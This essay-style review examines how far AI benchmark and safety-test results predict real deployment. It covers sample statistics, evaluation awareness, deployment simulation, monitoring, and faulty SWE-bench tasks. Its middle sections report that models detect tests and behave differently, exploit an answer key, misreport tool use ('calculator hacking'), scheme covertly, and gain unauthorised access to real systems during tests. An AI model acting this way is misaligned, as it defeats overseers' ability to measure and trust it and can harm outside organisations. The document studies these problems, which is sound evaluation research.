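| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Kaur doesn't conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. A result with no harmful answers on 520 prompts is strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, since it is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. The same result is only weak evidence for a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A single harmful answer would be more informative about those two rates, since it is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher one.

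These figures treat every prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result is then about 1.1% instead of 0.6%.

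Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose an expert's campaign would expose a failure in 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to find nothing with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. To get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response. But if the expert's campaign would also expose a failure in 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to find nothing with an acceptable model. Interpreting a campaign that finds nothing therefore requires knowing how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

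Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To estimate the real ones, testers have to try the same campaign on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the results. Testers also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because the expert adapts each attempt based on the previous ones.

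### Test prompts and real requests

Kaur checked distributional validity by comparing the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same result.

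Most people don't ask chatbots for anything dangerous, so a good benchmark of attacks ought to look unlike ordinary use. It would be fairer to compare the benchmarks with real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of these. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than making the existing benchmarks bigger.

We can't use a clean result on a safety benchmark to put an upper limit on harm in deployment unless we can link the test to real use. If the benchmark leaves out 2% of the requests a model receives, just as the coding benchmark left out vague requests, the model could pass and still fail on all of them. That would be 20,000 failures in a million requests.

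On structural generalization, Kaur relies on other researchers' findings that models sometimes refuse a request but answer it when someone rephrases or translates it. Kaur recommends that developers report how consistently a model behaves across rewordings, and how much worse it does against new kinds of attack than against familiar ones. Training makes this condition especially hard to assess. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks, the same worry Cronbach and Meehl had about coached pupils.

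### Models that can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it guessed from the oddly specific questions that they came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

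Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the tool found signs that the model recognised an evaluation in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test for destructive actions in coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In an alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts.

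A model looks much better at recognising tests when researchers ask it directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model may detect much more when prompted than it considers while working. In 27% of cases in a suite of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals against its developers' wishes), GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated.

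A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so to find out whether recognition matters, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, did this after training models not to scheme. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose substantially when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and fell when they inserted such reasoning. At least part of the apparent improvement in safety therefore depended on the models believing they were in a test.

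*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. It used a model built to produce a particular marker when it treats a task as an evaluation, even if the rest of its output never mentions one. Telling the model that a task was an evaluation made the marker more frequent on every set of tasks, and telling it that the task was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Telling it only that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model. The experiment shows that a sentence of context can control a model's behaviour almost completely, but it doesn't show how often this happens in models that weren't built to do it.

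Other researchers use a technique called steering. They find a pattern of activity inside the network that accompanies evaluation awareness, then strengthen or weaken it while the model works. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which steering made a model behave more as it would in deployment.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no sign that evaluation awareness had hidden self-preservation bias. Qwen3-30B-Thinking showed the bias in 33.2% of cases. If evaluation awareness had been masking the bias, suppressing awareness should have raised this figure. Instead, steering lowered it, to 22.4% in one direction and 27.0% in the other. Since awareness can't both raise and lower the figure, the steering may have disrupted the model, and the results varied a lot anyway. The researchers couldn't steer Claude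 4.5 Haiku, which showed little self-preservation bias (12.7%) but the most evaluation awareness of any model in the sample (42.6%). Its low score may reflect a weak bias, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models sometimes misbehave in tests to give researchers what they seem to expect. In GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening patterns linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening patterns linked to scheming. Further training that made models more sycophantic also made them better at noticing signs of a test. If this reading is right, some alarming results from safety tests exaggerate the danger.

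Together, these experiments give good evidence that awareness can change measured behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the behaviour being tested. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to every failure rate.

### Reporting the difference

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly. Let $P_T$ be how often a model shows some behaviour in test-like conditions, and $P_D$ how often it does so on the same tasks in conditions like those of deployment. The Evaluation Differential is

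$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D.$$

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence suggests the differential is $-20$ percentage points. The rate in deployment would then be 25%, so the claim would be false even though the test rate was well below the claimed limit.

An average score can't reveal this problem. If half the tasks in a set have obvious signs of being a test, a model that behaves safely on all of those and none of the others scores 50%. A model that behaves safely half the time on both kinds gets the same score, but the first model would be far more dangerous in use. As with the pairs that Mansouri and Arai looked for, running more tasks wouldn't distinguish the two models.

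The proposal includes an audit called TRACE. An auditor writes down the developer's claim, reruns a sample of the tests in conditions like those of deployment, and checks which details of the setting affect the results. The auditor then reports the original claim beside the one the evidence supports, and how much of the original holds up depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What remains if conduct differs between test and use |
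|---|---|
| The model can deceive a user | The claim stands for the conditions of the test, because the model did it there |
| The model deceives users in 5% of conversations | The figure becomes a rough range, or a limit in one direction |
| The model deceives users in at most 10% of conversations | The developer withdraws the claim for deployment if the difference is large enough to reverse it |
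| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the difference | The claim counts as weakened, and the report states what evidence would settle it |

The difficult part is building the deployment-like conditions. If the model can tell that these are also a test, the measured difference may be close to zero even though it behaves quite differently in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest having people try to distinguish the two conditions, but acknowledge that a model may notice things that people don't. They have applied the audit only to published accounts of past incidents, so it isn't yet clear how well it would work on a new model. The table would still be useful to someone who can't run the audit, because it shows which claims depend most on the model behaving the same way in deployment as in testing.

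### The four views and a test that affects its own result

A test changes the behavior that testers see but not how the model behaves in deployment, and testers then mistake what they see for deployment behavior. On the stipulation view, the test still represents deployment because its makers declare that it does, but it represents deployment inaccurately, and the declaration doesn't help anyone find out how inaccurately.

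On the licensing view, experts could write every scenario carefully and agree on its proper use, but their approval would apply only to testing models that can't recognise the scenarios as tests, and the next model might. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside organisation that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable.

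The fit view has to treat fit as depending partly on the system being tested. Making a benchmark's tasks more like real ones usually improves its fit, but even an exact copy of a real task will fit badly if something around it reveals to the system that it is a test. The same benchmark might also fit one AI model and not another, so in Frigg and Nguyen's terms, each AI model might need its own key.

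The validity view seems best suited to the problem because, under it, "the model behaves the same way in use" is an assumption that needs evidence, and some inferences can survive if the assumption fails. However, the view loses one of its main advantages here, which was that a good enough record of predicting behaviour in use could justify even chess puzzles as a benchmark. Nobody has such a record for rare or catastrophic harms, and a record from older models might not hold for one that recognises the test. People who rely on a safety benchmark therefore need some independent reason to think that conduct in the test resembles conduct in use, as the fit view requires.

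### Making tests more realistic

Changing a test's format to make it harder to recognize will probably help least with the models that people worry about most. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a typical test name. Designers can easily change these details, but *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models depend less on format and more on the situation described.

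Situations are harder to imitate, especially for a coding agent that reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real piece of work and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When they gave the simulator the original project's code, records of past tool responses and other help, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The result is impressive, but it comes from OpenAI's internal coding work, where they had the complete state of the code.

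Testers could let a model act on real systems instead of simulated ones, but its mistakes could then affect real people. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests. The rate should not be expected to hold for the released product, because the tested model lacked its safeguards and the task called for hacking.

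### Building tests from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to use real ChatGPT conversations instead of invented scenarios. They take a conversation with identifying details removed, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader checks each reply for misbehaviour, and the rate it finds becomes the forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is in use, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations to test the forecast.

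They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use, and fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

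The simulation did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The baseline's forecasts were no worse overall, although the simulation had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation did better where rates changed a lot, with the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories, and a warning matters most in those cases. But developers don't know before a release which rates will change.

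Its largest error was in predicting what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their simulation and the live system, and say they have since fixed one of the likely causes.

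The simulated conversations almost completely solved the problem of recognition. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. This strongly supports the fit view, because the improvement came from using the real material instead of imitating it.

The method is weakest for the rarest harms. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also contain no examples of what people will do with new tools. The forecasts exclude OpenAI's corporate customers, conversations with attached files, and developers who build on its models.

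Outside evaluators usually can't use the method in this form because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies keep users' conversations private. So Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better-behaved of two models gave the right answer 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to justify approving a release.

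### Watching models after release

Companies can also monitor a model once people are using it. This avoids the question of whether a test resembles deployment, but some harm may occur before anyone notices. Monitoring works best for failures that are fairly common and reversible. Monitoring also has to continue, because behaviour can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single release than between successive models, although OpenAI had also changed its instructions to the models during those periods.

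Monitoring can miss serious incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It discovered the fourth, which had happened in January, while gathering transcripts for METR in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

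These were records of tests and training, which a company can search freely, but it may have less access to what its customers do in deployment. The models had also been told that nothing around them was real, so we can't easily tell how they would have behaved if they had known the truth. Still, the incidents show that it isn't safe to treat what a model does as only a test when it is connected to the internet.

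### Claiming less, and how reviewers judge the claims

The easiest response is to make narrower claims. A developer whose model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could say that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.6%, instead of saying that it found no harmful behaviour. Kaur provides a form for reporting such results, including the number of independent trials, the upper bound and the distance between the test prompts and real use. Developers can fill in most of it without new measurements. Yet in nine public reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful answers and the exact number of trials. Narrower claims prevent people from being misled, but they don't make anyone safer, and a developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

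The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in the world. It concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

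Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and copying itself to other computers. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the test (external validity). Some studies covered more than one ability or tendency, so there were 25 ratings of each kind. For external validity, the raters gave 24 ratings of "proceed with caution", one of "insufficient" and none of "reasonable".

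Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The poor ratings count against reassuring results as much as alarming ones. They also suspect that no responsible experiment could earn a high rating for the most dangerous abilities. For example, the most realistic way to test whether a model would copy itself across the internet is to give it the chance, which would be irresponsible.

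Their ratings depend partly on judgement and cover only models from mid-2025 or earlier. One conclusion already looks out of date. They judged it "weakly implausible" that models have situational awareness, the ability to understand their own circumstances, which includes evaluation awareness. Some of the studies behind that judgement tested other aspects of situational awareness, such as whether models know facts about themselves. But GPT-5.2 identified tests almost perfectly, which leaves little doubt that newer models can recognise an evaluation.

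A developer can also combine many kinds of evidence into one argument, as Anthropic does in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. This is close to a validity argument. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, several of the claims could be wrong together, because more than one of them relies on tests of the models' conduct.

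METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

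Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. Their main reason for reassurance also weakens as models become more capable. Once a company can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, it will have to argue that the model wouldn't cause one, and behavior in tests is least reliable as evidence for that claim.

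## Whether acceptance by a community is a sign of fit

Most people who rely on an AI evaluation can't repeat it or check it against real use, so they tend to trust evaluations that others accept. That acceptance might mean that a benchmark has passed peer review, appears in every laboratory's announcements, or satisfies a regulator. On Boesch's account, a community's work on a model settles what the model represents. Whether that work also makes conclusions drawn from the model reliable is a separate question.

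Acceptance is a sign of fit only if communities are more likely to accept benchmarks that fit than benchmarks that don't. Suppose 30% of new coding benchmarks would predict results in use well. If researchers adopt 60% of these and 40% of the others, only 39% of the adopted benchmarks predict well, not much better than the 30% expected from picking at random. If they adopt only 6% of the others, the figure rises to 81%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but we can look at what evidence communities ask for before they accept a benchmark and what makes them stop using one.

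### What conference reviewers accept

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks that had passed peer review at leading conferences. (Bean also led the Oxford chatbot trial.) The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, which left 522. Then 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

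| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Some of these figures are generous. Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas, such as "harmlessness", and the 53.4% includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. The comparison with a more realistic setting is the closest to evidence of fit, and more than two thirds of the papers passed peer review without making it.

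About one in eight papers used only tasks drawn from easily available data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Only 16% of the papers help readers judge whether the difference between two scores could be due to chance. This is hard to excuse even by the field's own standards, because someone who only wants to compare models still needs to know that, though she doesn't need evidence about hospitals or software companies.

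The percentages are rough, because when two experts judged the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also fit its target even if nobody has shown that it does. The review didn't cover rejected papers, so we can't tell from it whether peer review improves the odds of fit. Still, publication at a leading conference doesn't mean that anyone has compared a benchmark with real use.

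### How older benchmarks gained their standing

Researchers worried about this before chatbots became popular. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compared the field's favourite benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

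Their two main examples were ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly by practical considerations, such as licensing, file formats and whether systems still had room to improve. ImageNet's makers took their categories almost unchanged from a database of English words, and about 45% of the images came from the United States, compared with around 1% from China. These were reasonable ways to set up a shared contest, but they were no reason to think that the winner could understand language or recognise objects in general.

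Companies used benchmark scores as if they measured general ability. In 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues wrote a position paper, so their examples don't show how common such claims were.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used a large online catalogue of machine-learning papers to measure how researchers chose datasets between 2015 and 2020. In more than half of the research areas, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data created for a different task. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision but only 27.4% in language processing. In image generation, an extreme case, only about 7.5% of papers used evaluation data made for that task.

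Researchers used borrowed datasets more than those created in their own area, even though most areas had created more datasets than they had borrowed. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample. Koch and colleagues suggest that a well-known dataset brings social credibility as well as scientific evidence. A researcher who wants to publish therefore has a reason to choose a dataset that reviewers will recognise, even if a lesser-known one suits the task better.

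There are also good reasons to concentrate on a few datasets. Researchers need a shared test to compare methods, and only rich institutions can afford to build some kinds of data. People who borrow a dataset sometimes add new labels to suit their task. Koch and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the borrowed datasets were worse. But their figures suggest that popularity depends on several things besides fit, which makes it a weaker sign of fit.

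A benchmark's loss of acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. MS-Celeb-1M, one of the most popular face-recognition datasets, was withdrawn by its owners after a privacy controversy. The controversy was a good reason to stop using the dataset, but it was unrelated to how well the dataset predicted performance in use.

### How SWE-bench Verified won and lost its standing

SWE-bench Verified is a harder test of the licensing view, because people with relevant expertise checked it unusually carefully. Before screening tasks for it, each developer had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three developers assigned to it found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions.

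The developers checked whether each task was clear and fair. OpenAI didn't ask them whether a maintainer would accept a fix that passed the tests, or whether a system that did well on these projects would do well on others. The screening was therefore good evidence that the tasks were better than before, but little evidence that the scores would predict anything on the engineering manager's project.

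Laboratories widely adopted the benchmark anyway and routinely reported their scores on it when announcing new models. Brand and Denain called it one of the best public tests of coding agents, but judged that there was a high risk that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had given the same warning when it released the benchmark in August 2024, so the community knew about this weakness when it accepted the benchmark.

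OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that the screening had also missed many faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The tests for one such task came from a change that repaired three faults, but the description covered only one of them.

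Altogether, the engineers found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, although Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%. Models could still pass some of these tasks by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, and the software version that introduced it.

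Scores kept rising after OpenAI stopped reporting them. In that April's Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, put the top score at 93.9%. A system with that score failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty ones. A very good programmer might guess some of what the tests required, but memory very likely played a part.

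Licensing arguably worked here. Experts found the faults, published examples that anyone could check, and advised other developers to stop using the scores. Boesch counts such criticism as part of a scientific practice, and we would have less reason to trust a community that never changed its mind.

The timing weakens the case. OpenAI took 18 months to act on a danger it had described at the start. It began asking what was wrong after the top score had risen by only six points in six months, when the benchmark was also becoming less useful for telling the best models apart. Its reasons were faulty tests and memorised answers, and it didn't compare the scores with maintainers' decisions. METR published its study of those decisions about two weeks later.

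It is also not clear that "the community" withdrew anything. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still documents how it runs the test. SWE-bench's website still offers the 500 tasks "for reliable evaluation". Press argued that developers whose models haven't reached the top score still have room to improve. These positions are easier to reconcile if we consider how each group uses the scores, since a test that can't separate the best models may still show that a small model is improving. The community's criticism seems to have worked fairly well, if slowly, at maintaining a tool for comparing models, but the manager could learn very little from it about how many fixes her maintainers would accept.

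### When the test changes what people mean

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, makes a more radical objection to treating acceptance as a sign of fit. Building a benchmark for an ability requires deciding what counts as evidence of it. Researchers then treat high scores as a sign of the ability and design systems to get them. Eventually they come to think of the ability as whatever the benchmark detects. The benchmark then seems to fit perfectly, and everyone accepts it, but only because it has changed what they are looking for.

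This differs from contamination, in which systems have seen the answers. It also differs from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Under Goodhart's law, the thing people want to measure stays the same, but Kalaitzidis thinks it can change. Suppose AI companies start to call any system that fixes clearly described bugs a "software engineer". The scores of such systems rise, people agree that the benchmark measures software engineering, and they stop mentioning design work or vague customer requests.

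Kalaitzidis's detailed example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns on its own. They complain that today's systems learn essentially nothing once people start using them, but they propose to test new systems by how many attempts they need to learn a task, compared with humans, and how many hours of exposure they need to learn a language. Kalaitzidis objects that these tests measure only the result. Some of the theories of learning behind the proposal require a system to adjust continually to its surroundings, but a system could do well on the tests without doing this. By Kalaitzidis's standard, a benchmark fails if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass it, or if it can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

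That standard is stricter than many users need. The manager wants fixes that her maintainers will accept, and she may not care what mechanism produced them. One worked example can't show that a whole field has changed what it means by a word. Kalaitzidis does say that the approach would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as benchmarks designed by this method. That would be a good experiment, but someone would first have to build the new benchmarks.

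The circularity objection also depends on the benchmark being the only way to judge a model's ability. Maintainers decide whether to merge a change by their own standards, whatever AI researchers mean by "software engineering", which is why METR could find a gap between benchmark results and maintainers' decisions. We have no equally independent way to judge whether a model can reason, so the objection is much stronger for benchmarks of reasoning.

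Fit can also improve because the work changes. If the manager's company starts writing clearer bug reports and more tests so that an AI system can handle them, her project will become more like SWE-bench, and the scores will predict her results better. The company might still be worse off if her engineers spend more time preparing the work than the system saves them, which she could find out only by looking at what the company releases.

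### Whether criticism and replacement are enough

A defender of current practice could reply that researchers correct this circularity themselves by openly criticising benchmarks and building better ones. Press argued something similar, saying that all benchmarks eventually saturate and that the SWE-bench team has therefore been working on successors. The history of SWE-bench Verified's first replacement supports this argument less well.

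When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had found fewer memorised answers in SWE-Bench Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted the benchmark for a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety.

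The day after OpenAI's recommendation, someone who had audited the full set reported in a LessWrong post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and that the benchmark's maintainers hadn't replied to a message about it. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied answers from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

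OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

| Benchmark | What people checked before recommending it | What they found later |
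|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Whether the original fix made failing tests pass | Developers rejected 68.3% of the tasks they screened |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether each task was clear and its tests fair | Faults in at least 16% of tasks, and fixes that models had memorised |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Whether models had memorised the fixes | Faults in about 30% of tasks |

Open criticism works in the sense that people found and publicly reported every fault in the last column. But similar faults came back because the method of building the benchmarks stayed the same. All three take their tasks from past changes to real projects and use the tests that came with those changes. OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every possible solution. It now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically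 for testing AI. FrontierCode, whose tasks and criteria come from maintainers, already works this way, so replacing a benchmark can change the assumptions behind it as well as its tasks.

AI systems are making audits cheaper, which should help people find faults sooner. However, human reviewers named overly lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Lenient tests make systems look better than they are, so a buyer has particular reason to want human reviewers to look for them.

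### Regulators and outside assessors

A regulator can demand evidence that a research community doesn't ask for. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. This mainly prescribes a procedure, and the "state of the art" depends largely on what experts accept at the time. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, also agree that their evaluations will have external validity, so that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test.

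Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, look mostly at AI used to make decisions about individuals. They note that the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover developers' assumptions about what their data measure and represent. (Those rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.) In the United States, NIST's voluntary guidance explicitly mentions external validity and recommends that organisations document their assumptions, consult experts in the field, and respond when someone uses a system outside its tested conditions.

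Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to go further and require a "Validity Case", which is very close to a validity argument. In their example, a model accurately predicts which employees will stay for a year. Managers read a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer proposes to reject such applicants automatically. The evidence supports only the prediction, and only for the kind of people the employer has hired before. An assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence. The assessor would also not allow automatic rejection until there was evidence that the predictions hold for all applicants and that rejecting people this way improves hiring.

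Each use of a system would require its own evidence of fit. The company that makes the system would supply evidence of what it can do, but whoever deploys it would have to show that the evidence applies locally. A hospital, for instance, couldn't rely only on an exam score from the supplier. The assessor could approve a limited use, ask for more evidence, or suspend the system and have the institution reconsider past decisions.

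Affected people would have more say than under the other arrangements. Their knowledge of the consequences would help set the standard of evidence, before testing where possible. Someone judged by the system could demand reasons and a review by a person with the power to change the decision. The burden of proof would stay with the institution, so an applicant wouldn't have to prove her diligence. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether Validity Cases improve decisions, and that a completed form provides no assurance by itself.

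Outside assessors can examine evidence that the public never sees. In the review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's staff judged whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion, which goes further than checking that it had followed a procedure. Their access to unpublished material made their approval more informative, but Anthropic's power to veto publication made it less informative, because readers might never have heard if METR had withheld approval. The review also gave no formal role to the people a failure would harm.

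### Evaluation Cards

Better reporting would help people decide which results to accept. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that collects scattered information about models, benchmarks and results into standard records. These records show who reported a score, which settings they used, and whether others got similar results. Readers can also trace a reported score to the exact test used. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH traces back to a subset called MATH-500.

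Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. So people often accept scores that nobody else has checked, and a second party would have a good chance of getting a different number.

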